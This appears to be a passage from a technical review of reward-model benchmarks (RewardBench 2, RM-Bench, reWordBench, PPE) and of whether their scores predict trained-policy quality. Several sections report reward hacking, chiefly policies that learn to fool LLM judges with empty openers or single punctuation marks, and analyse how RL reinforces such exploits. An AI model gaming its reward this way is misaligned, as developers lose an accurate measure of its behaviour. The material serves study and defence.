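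For Factuality, the researchers asked models for both ordinary answers and answers with subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. If both models missed an error, a wrong answer could still count as right. The filter probably also removed some of the hardest items. The reward models spotted deliberate errors more easily than natural ones, but using only natural errors would have left fewer items.

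In the precise instruction following domain, each prompt has an added constraint that a program can check exactly, such as "Answer without the letter u". All four responses come from the same model, which makes it harder for a reward model to find the right one by general quality alone. The benchmark leaves out constraints that made the answers worse, such as a rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet.

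For Math, the reference answer is the most common one among five sampled from each model. Differences in rounding and units made automatic matching unreliable, even with a language model as the grader, so people checked every item.

The wrong responses in Focus are good answers to slightly different questions, which a language model wrote by altering the original prompts. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one wrong response discusses the environmental effects of the bombings. The researchers checked that the method worked but didn't check each item.

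For the Safety items, the researchers used models of widely varying quality, because most recent ones correctly declined the harmful requests. To get enough wrong responses, they included deliberately unsafe models and used instructions that bypass a model's safety training. They left out several kinds of request for which the right behavior is disputed. Every item has one refusal and three responses that comply, so a reward model that favored all refusals would score well. The older benchmark, RewardBench, can reveal that fault because it includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, so it is still useful to developers who worry about excessive refusals.

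### The Ties rule

The prompts in the Ties domain have several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A reward model should score every correct answer above any wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores.

The scoring combines two tests. The first requires every valid answer to score higher than every invalid one. The second requires the gap between the lowest valid score and the highest invalid score to be larger than the spread between the highest and lowest valid scores. The table applies both tests to three imaginary reward models, each scoring three valid answers and one invalid answer, "brown".

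| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Green | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Violet | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Brown (invalid) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Lowest valid minus highest invalid | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Spread of the valid answers | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Every valid answer beats brown | yes | yes | no |
| Gap exceeds spread | yes | no | no |

Model B would get full marks on an ordinary accuracy test, but the spread among its scores for the correct answers is much larger than the gap between the lowest of them and brown. Suppose the four answers form a GRPO group, where each answer's weight is its reward's distance from the group mean in standard deviations. With Model A, the weights are about +1.04 for red, +0.45 for green, +0.15 for violet and −1.64 for brown, so training makes every correct answer more probable. With Model B, they are +1.57, +0.11, −0.62 and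 −1.06, so training makes violet less probable even though it is correct, and the policy learns to say "red".

### What the scores show

The best score in the paper was 84.1, from the 8-billion-parameter reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated pairs. The table compares this model with a specialized judge, a general-purpose model used as a judge, and the 27-billion-parameter reward model that led RewardBench in October 2024.

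| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | LMUnit (72B judge) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | Skywork-Reward (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 40.3 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 70.5 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 93.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 75.8 |

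All 21 models in the paper's list of top scorers did worst on precise instruction following. This weakness may matter less when a program can check the constraint, because a developer who wants answers without the letter "u" can use that program as the reward. It matters more for constraints that no program can check, which the benchmark doesn't test.

The judges had a small advantage over the reward models. The researchers asked each judge to pick the best of four responses and, in a separate test, to rate each response from 1 to 10, then kept the better result. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, so the researchers awarded partial credit, such as half a point for a two-way tie at the top. Equal ratings probably help judges in the Ties domain, since valid answers with the same rating have no spread.

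The average score weights the six domains equally, although some are small. Precise instruction following has only 160 prompts, so at an accuracy of 66.3% its standard error is about 3.7 points, compared with about one point for the average. The first model's two-point lead over the second is therefore some evidence that it is better, but gaps of a few tenths of a point further down the list mean very little.

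Reward models with similar averages can also differ widely in individual domains. The researchers trained one reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the preference pairs used for Tulu 3, an open family of language models, and another on Skywork's preference pairs. The Tulu version averaged 69.4 and the Skywork version 70.5. But the Tulu version led by 13 points on Factuality, 75.4 to 62.5, and the Skywork version led by 16 on Focus, 92.3 to 76.2. Training on both collections raised the average to 72.8. The starting model also affected the scores. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got 71.6 on Math, slightly more than one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times larger.

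### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that differences between them carry little information. RewardBench became saturated within its first year. The best four-category score rose from ArmoRM's 90.8 to 93.8 in October 2024. After filtering their training data further, Liu and colleagues reached 96.8 with an unreleased version. They wrote that they could not tell whether such high scores came from a better reward signal or from overfitting to the benchmark.

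Small differences between RewardBench scores near 94 are hard to distinguish from chance, because the standard error is about half a point. Liu and colleagues used the benchmark to compare eight training objectives and concluded that the standard Bradley-Terry objective was the best, at 93.8. Four of the alternatives scored between 93.3 and 93.7. All eight reward models were tested on the same items, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.1 points is still weak evidence. A team that repeatedly uses RewardBench scores to choose training settings will also tend to pick ones that happen to suit the benchmark's particular items.

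The scores are also higher than the rate at which people agree with the labels. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to compare pairs from RewardBench, the people agreed with its labels on 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 89.1% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model that scores 96.8 could be better than a hurried person at finding bugs, or it could have learned regularities in how the researchers built the pairs, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

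RewardBench 2 leaves more room for scores to improve than the original RewardBench. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.8 on the original and 75.8 on RewardBench 2. Part of the drop comes from the change from pairs to lists of four, since a pairwise accuracy of 93.8% would give about 83% on lists of four if errors were independent. The rest presumably comes from harder material and the new domains.

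There is some evidence that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark, RewardBench. For 17 reward models that the researchers trained themselves, scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97. The relationship was weaker for other developers' models, which the researchers take as a possible sign of such tuning. The 0.97 figure is inflated because the 17 include three very poor models trained on deliberately reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation falls to about 0.9.

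### Contamination

Contamination is overlap between a benchmark and the data used to train the models it tests. While Liu and colleagues were writing their 2024 paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in their training data might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B only the text that normally comes before a user's message and having it generate the message. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them.

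The RewardBench team provided a script that looks for sequences of 7 to 13 words that appear in both the training data and RewardBench. It flagged 5,402 prompts in the Skywork data. Liu and colleagues removed the flagged pairs that came from Magpie Ultra. This left 445 flagged prompts, so they had removed 4,957 of about 82,000 pairs. The number of RewardBench prompts with a match in the training data fell only from 673 to 460. The script also flagged 15,349 prompts in Preference 700K, a collection that many open reward models had used. These matched 800 RewardBench prompts.

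After the removal, the scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller reward model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. They should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Liu and colleagues got almost the same results when they removed every pair with a flagged prompt. They suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with those in RewardBench. Chance could explain such small changes, but they show no sign of a large benefit from contamination.

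This is less surprising than it would be for an ordinary test of a language model. A language model that has seen a mathematics question and its answer can repeat the answer, but a reward model that has seen a prompt still has to compare two responses, and its training data may contain neither. Overlap in the responses and their labels would be more serious, and a script that compares only prompts can't detect it. Word matching also misses paraphrases and can flag prompts that share only a common phrase.

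Contamination can affect several benchmarks at once because some of them share prompts. RM-Bench, which tests whether a response's style sways a reward model, uses prompts from RewardBench, as do a multilingual benchmark and one that adds typos and paraphrases. A training set that overlaps with RewardBench may therefore overlap with all of them, and good scores on several of these benchmarks are not independent evidence. The human prompts in RewardBench 2 avoided this problem when they were new, but now that they are published, later training sets can include them.

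## What do controlled edits and searches for exploits reveal?

The two responses in a benchmark pair usually differ in many ways, so a correct ranking doesn't show which difference the reward model responded to. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the model might have responded to the mistake in the wrong solution or to the human style of the right one. A controlled edit changes one feature of a response and leaves the rest alone, so any change in the score must come from the edit.

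Some edits should lower the score. If a tester changes 16:15 to 16:05 in the correct response to the train question, a good reward model should score it lower. Other edits should leave the ranking unchanged. If the tester adds the same heading to both responses, the one with the right time should still score higher. A signal needs to pass both kinds of test, because a reward model that gave every response the same score would be unaffected by headings but would also fail to penalize the wrong time.

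Very few edits leave a response's quality exactly the same. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that putting a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a slightly lower score could be justified. They therefore usually make the same edit to both responses in a pair and check whether the reward model still ranks them in the same order.

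### RM-Bench: right and wrong answers in three styles

A tester can also improve only the wrong answer's style, to see whether style outweighs correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) do this systematically in *RM-Bench*, which has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so a reward model can't succeed by recognizing a stronger model's writing. For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results.

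A right answer and a wrong one can differ by a single word. One right answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown headings and lists. Comparing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy covers the three comparisons where the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy covers the three where the styles match, and hard accuracy covers the three where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

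Suppose a reward model gives an answer one point if it is correct, and adds nothing if it is concise, 1.2 points if it is detailed, or 2.4 if it is detailed and uses Markdown. The table shows the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | +1.0 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Right, detailed | +2.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
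| Right, Markdown | +3.4 | +2.2 | +1.0 |

The right answer wins six of the nine comparisons, for an average of 67%. Accuracy is 100% on the easy and normal comparisons and zero on the hard ones. This reward model would get a perfect score on a benchmark whose right answers were never plainer than the wrong ones. Even on RM-Bench, its average would have ranked it 12th among the nearly 40 models in the paper.

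Real reward models were less extreme, but many had the same weakness.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2 (7B) | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scored 92.5 on RewardBench, had the best average but was below chance on the hard comparisons, with 28.4% accuracy on those in mathematics. The last two models, BTRM-Qwen2 and SOLAR, have almost the same average, but BTRM-Qwen2 favors elaborate answers, while SOLAR does slightly better when the right answer is the plainer one. A developer who saw only the averages would think the two models were interchangeable. Some papers still report only the average over the nine comparisons as their RM-Bench result,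 including *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which does so for its judges.

The scores in the table are from October 2024, so they are weak evidence about current reward models. The styles are also imperfectly matched. In chat, the wrong detailed answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so a model that favors longer answers is at a slight disadvantage even in the "normal" comparisons. A 40-token summary of a 406-token answer may also leave out the error that made the full answer wrong. This could affect the easy and normal comparisons but not the hard ones, where the wrong answer is never the concise version.

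One proposed remedy is a reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Nemotron-340B-Reward does this, and Liu, Yao and colleagues checked whether its correctness score separated right answers from wrong ones. It did for safety, where the right answer is often a refusal and the wrong one is compliance, but in mathematics and code the scores largely overlapped.

### Rewriting RewardBench

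Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to the items in RewardBench, none of which should change which response is better. Some are mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate natural noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and text that has been through speech recognition. The rest each target one subject. For code, one shortens the variable names in both responses, and another adds misleading comments.

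The researchers tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench, seven that output a score and three language models that compare responses. The edits lowered the accuracy of all ten, sometimes to below chance. In every RewardBench mathematics pair, the right solution puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. The most revealing edit swapped these formats, and one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. At least 22 points of its score had therefore depended on formatting unrelated to the mathematics.

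The edits also changed the ranking of the reward models. Of the seven scoring models, the one that did best on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations. Even when a model still ranked the responses in the same order, its scores often changed a lot. This could matter in reinforcement learning, where the size of each reward affects the update.

Wu and colleagues then tried to train a more robust reward model. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each training response and added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The table compares this model with one trained in the ordinary way.

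| RewardBench category | Ordinary: original → edited | With penalty: original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty made the drops smaller, even for edits quite unlike paraphrasing, but partly because the robust model did worse on the original items. In Chat, this accounted for 3.1 of the 7.4 points by which the drop shrank. In Safety, the robust model did worse on both the original and the edited items. Whether the penalty is worth using depends on which texts the reward model will score in training.

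### Searching for extreme scores

Controlled edits test for weaknesses that someone has already thought of. Searching for any input that the signal scores far too high or too low can reveal others.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran an exhaustive search on ten highly ranked reward models. They asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, then scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer and ranked the results. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

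The rankings differed sharply, even between reward models from the same developer, so models with similar benchmark scores may reward quite different things. The models also overvalued common words. They distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, but a negatively worded question reversed this. Most worryingly, they systematically gave low scores to words for some groups of people, including Black people, Jews and gay people. One model ranked a word for Black people near the bottom, among words for killers and massacres.

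Christian and colleagues suggest that this could be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If a group's name appears mostly in hateful responses, which annotators reject, a reward model could learn to penalize the name along with the hatred. A policy trained on that reward might then avoid mentioning the group. The exhaustive search covers only one-word answers, but the researchers also used gradients to search for longer sequences with high or low scores, and found similar biases.

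In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws in judges that have a reference answer. The judge sees the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response is correct, which should be fairly easy. But in one of their training runs, like the policy in Gupta and Joshi's example, the policy learned that a bare opening phrase was enough to earn a reward from the judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply.

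The researchers then tested many judges with ten responses that contained no answer, some just a single punctuation mark. The table gives the false positive rates on a set of factual and commonsense questions.

| Judge | Average of the ten | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialized) | 4.6% | 26.7% |
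| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The worst rate matters more than the average because a policy in training can settle on whichever response fools the verifier most often. General-Verifier's average rate is fairly low, but one empty response fooled it about a quarter of the time here and 66.8% of the time on a set of math problems. o1 had low rates here, but one of the ten responses fooled it 10.8% of the time on another dataset.

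Larger judges were often easier to fool than smaller ones. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote of several verdicts, didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably. One possible explanation is that a judge that sees the question starts to solve it and then compares its own solution with the reference.

To train a better judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, marked these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. False positive rates fell to almost zero on most datasets, though the larger of their two judges still accepted some of the empty responses about 5% of the time on one dataset. The smaller judge hadn't just learned to reject everything, since its agreement with human verdicts had a kappa of 0.90. The ten test responses weren't in the training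 data, but they resemble the first sentences that were, so a very different exploit might still work.

### Auditing social bias

Controlled edits can also measure social bias by changing only the group a sentence mentions or the stereotype it expresses. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) score 27 models, including some policies trained with DPO, and analyze five reward models in detail.

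One of their tests uses StereoSet, a dataset that gives a short context and three possible next sentences: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. If a reward model prefers the contradicting sentence to the stereotype in a share p of pairs, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Zero means no preference, and a negative value means the model favors the stereotype. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had a nearly neutral overall value of −0.037, but its results by type of stereotype are very different.

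| Type | Pairs | Log-odds | Share preferring the contradicting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite. On race, seven favored the stereotype and seven favored the sentence contradicting it, so the biases cancel out across the models.

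A second test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone at work. The Skywork model preferred the female version in 27% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B preferred it in 65%. ArmoRM had no clear preference on WinoGender, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet, so a developer who ran only WinoGender would have missed this bias.

A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. Of the five models, InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes most, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. The other four chose the relevant sentence in 87–95% of pairs. Best-of-N sampling with a model like InternLM2-7B could favor responses that ignore the prompt, though Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't test this.

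In their comparison of 24 models, a higher RewardBench score went with higher average accuracy on three datasets about safety, everyday morality and ethics (a rank correlation of 0.80), and with less preference for stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlations for race and religion mostly reflect differences between families of base models, since they vanish within families. For gender the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance, so a high RewardBench score is not evidence that a reward model is free of gender bias.

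### Would a policy ever write such text?

Many of these tests use strange inputs. A policy is unlikely to produce text full of lookalike characters from another alphabet, and chatbots aren't trained to name the greatest thing ever in one word. A reward model's mistakes on such text can't affect training if the policy never writes it.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez provide good evidence that strange inputs can make a reward model look worse than it is. In one test, every prompt asked the same question about whether an action was acceptable, and the reward model scored a description of an action as the response. The largest of their five models ranked the acceptable action higher in only 39.4% of properly matched pairs. When the prompt instead asked for a description of an acceptable action, it did so 99.6% of the time. InternLM2-7B's preference for irrelevant sentences also disappeared when the prompt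 asked it to continue the text, with the share falling from 56% to about 13%. Some of the gender results are unstable, since scoring the same WinoGender inputs in batches of a different size changed 2–20% of the decisions.

The usual reply is that training rewards a policy for exploiting flaws, so an input that is rare in a test can become common in a training run. Zhao and colleagues discovered the flaw in their judge only after their policy had found it. Pan and colleagues describe the problem more generally. As training changes the policy, its responses move further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

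Training can reinforce even a rare exploit. Suppose the starting policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 responses. A run that draws a million responses would include it about 100 times. If it appears in a GRPO group of eight where the other seven responses fail, it gets a weight of about +2.65, which makes the policy more likely to write it again.

The KL penalty limits this, but not by much. If a policy that wrote the exploit with probability p starts writing it every time, its KL divergence from the original policy is ln(1/p), or 9.2 for a probability of one in 10,000. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.46. If the exploit always earns a reward of 1, the policy gains by switching to it whenever its ordinary responses earn less than 0.54 on average. For an exploit with a probability of one in a trillion, the penalty would be 1.38, which is more than the reward, and the policy would almost certainly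 never sample it anyway.

The objection therefore applies only to some edits, and a tester can often identify them by computing the edited text's probability under the starting policy. GPT-4o writes long answers with Markdown by default, so RM-Bench's hard comparisons test a style that a policy will produce. A short phrase that announces a solution is also quite likely. Random typing errors in half the words are unlikely, although they may still appear in users' prompts. A low starting probability is less reassuring for long texts, because training can move a policy toward them gradually if each step raises the reward.

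Two experiments give some direct evidence that these tests matter for the outputs policies write. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four policies trained with PPO on different reward models. The policies whose reward models did better on the hard chat comparisons depended less on style for their own benchmark scores. Wu and colleagues used their robust reward model to pick the best of 64 responses and to choose responses for further training. The resulting outputs beat those obtained with the ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. However, the first experiment covered only four policies, and the judge in the second was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases for training.

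## Does a better benchmark score lead to a better trained model?

A reward model benchmark is useful to developers only if its scores predict how good a policy will be after training. To check this, researchers take several reward models with known scores, use each one to train a policy or select responses, and compare the results with the scores. They usually summarize the comparison with a Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the outcome rises in a straight line with the score, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if the outcome falls in a straight line. For scores based on accuracy, reported correlations range from 0.87 to below zero. Much of this spread comes from which reward models the researchers compared and how they used them.

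### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested reward models against human votes on the policies trained with them. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, the chosen response was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected response came from a random position in its ranking. The random positions were the same for all nine reward models. They then trained each copy on its pairs with DPO, so the training differed only in how the reward models ranked the same responses.

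Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The table shows the resulting ratings, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The other two columns cover only hard prompts and come from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same study. One gives pairwise accuracy on Arena votes, and the other gives the rank correlation, times 100, between the reward model's ranking of 20 language models and the voters' ranking.

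| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Ranking of 20 models | Rating of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 62.4 | 88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward (27B) | 56.6 | 95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 76 | 1173 |
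| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 86 | 1172 |

The best policy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated slightly below the starting policy's 1178, although the difference is within the margin of error of about 10 points. Two of these four were the Skywork models, which had scored 93.8 and 92.5 on RewardBench. Across all nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with lower policy ratings.

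Frick and colleagues' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), predicted the ratings better. One part contains 16,038 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other contains responses that a program can mark as correct or incorrect. Pairwise accuracy on the votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models had almost no correlation with the ratings. This is probably because errors cancel out when a reward model's judgments are averaged over hundreds of responses, whereas DPO learns from each judgment separately. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, ranked the language models almost perfectly but was right on only 56.6% of individual pairs.

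The researchers also found that a reward model's results on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average did, with the correlation for accuracy peaking at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak. This explanation is plausible, but nine policies are far too few to establish such a small improvement.

They are also too few to pin down the 0.77 itself. The standard way to get a confidence interval is to transform the correlation r into

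z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and its standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.22 to 1.82, or 0.22 to 0.95 when converted back to a correlation. The true relationship could be weak or almost perfect. Even this interval is too optimistic, because the researchers compared more than 70 combinations of metric and prompt category, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be too high.

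The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models. With the hard-prompt accuracies in the table, the correlation is 0.71 for all nine reward models but only 0.28 without those two. Four of the study's authors had also worked on Athene. The test votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena, so the study shows how well Arena votes predict other Arena votes. A developer whose users want something different from what Arena voters want can't assume the same correlation. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, accuracy on the votes predicted the adjusted ratings slightly less well, while the part of PPE based on correct answers predicted them as well as before.

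DPO is also a fairly easy test for a reward model. All the training responses came from the starting policy, so training could not reward any new exploit the policy discovered along the way. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO, which scores new responses throughout training, may require different qualities in a reward model.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold standard

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* avoids the cost of human votes by using a reward model as the gold standard. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served as the gold standard, with the other nine as substitutes. This gives 90 combinations of substitute and gold standard, although they aren't independent because they involve only ten models.

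For each combination, the researchers measured how often the two reward models ranked pairs from RewardBench in the same order. They also measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized for the substitute, and π\* is the policy optimized for the gold standard with the same settings. If J is 1.0 for π₀, 2.5 for π and 3.0 for π\*, the ratio is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75, which means that optimizing for the substitute achieved three quarters of the improvement that optimizing for the gold standard did.

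Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. To test accuracy as a way to choose a reward model, the researchers picked the most accurate substitute for each gold standard and scored it by where its policy ranked: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a random choice among nine. Choosing by accuracy is better than choosing at random, but it often misses the best reward model.

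The researchers expected PPO results to be harder to predict than best-of-N results, because best-of-N only selects among responses that the starting policy already writes. They also ran PPO without a KL penalty, which would have kept the policy closer to its starting point. Developers who use a penalty may see a stronger correlation.

The same experiment shows which test sets predict best:

- **Source of the responses.** Using responses from the policy's own model gave no consistent benefit. The rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. This weakens the case for always testing on the policy's own responses. However, the ten reward models differed only in random label noise, so they were unlikely to have flaws that only one model's writing would reveal.
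- **Quality of the responses.** For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring responses.
- **Number of responses per prompt.** With five responses per prompt instead of two, the rank correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. For a fixed number of human comparisons, it helped with best-of-N but made no significant difference with PPO.
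- **Prompts.** For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted the outcome on mathematics much better than accuracy on other prompts did. With PPO this pattern disappeared, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects responses to the others.

Calibration error, by contrast, had almost no relationship with the outcome. Its rank correlation was 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

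Reward models with similar accuracy could also behave very differently as optimization became stronger. The simplest theory treats the measured reward as the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the variances are σ_r² for the gold reward and σ² for the noise, a response that scores one point higher on the measured reward is expected to be better by

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

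points of gold reward. The researchers calculate the link between d and pairwise accuracy a numerically, but it can also be written as d = cos²(π(1 − a)), where π is the number 3.14. At 75% accuracy, half of the measured gain is real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% is.

Under this theory, the gold reward keeps rising as selection gets stronger, though more slowly than the measured reward. The results for one gold standard roughly matched this, as the gold reward hardly fell under stronger best-of-N selection. With a different gold standard, it fell for nearly all the substitutes, including ones with similar accuracy, so their errors can't have been independent noise. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether errors follow a pattern that optimization can exploit.

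### Best-of-16 and PPO favor different reward models

*RewardBench 2* includes a much larger test of best-of-N. An early 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, trained only on example responses, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average test scores of the responses they selected. The calculated interval is 0.82 to 0.91, which is too narrow because many of the reward models share training data or a base model.

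Of the individual domains, Factuality was the best predictor overall, and Math was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties had weaker correlations, but none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

The correlation was high partly because the policy was fairly weak. The researchers also tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses from these models were correct that it mattered less which one a reward model picked. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a policy that still makes many mistakes, and a developer with a stronger policy would need harder prompts to learn much from the same test.

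The researchers then trained the same policy using PPO with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. Before training, the policy scored 54.1. The table groups the reward models by how they were made.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, trained on Tulu pairs or both collections | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
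| Built on Tulu 3, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, trained only on Skywork pairs | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, benchmark scores differ by 19 points, but the policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2. Two reward models with the same base, data and training settings led to policies 0.8 points apart, so most of the variation within the group may be noise. Once a reward model is reasonably good, a higher score doesn't seem to help PPO in this setup. *RewardBench 2* cites Ivison and colleagues (2024), who also found that reward models with different accuracies gave similar PPO results.

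The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, yet one of them raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Their training data can't explain this. Among reward models trained on both preference collections with the same settings, one built on Tulu 3 produced a policy that scored 60.4, while two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8. Using a smaller KL penalty in PPO didn't close the gap.

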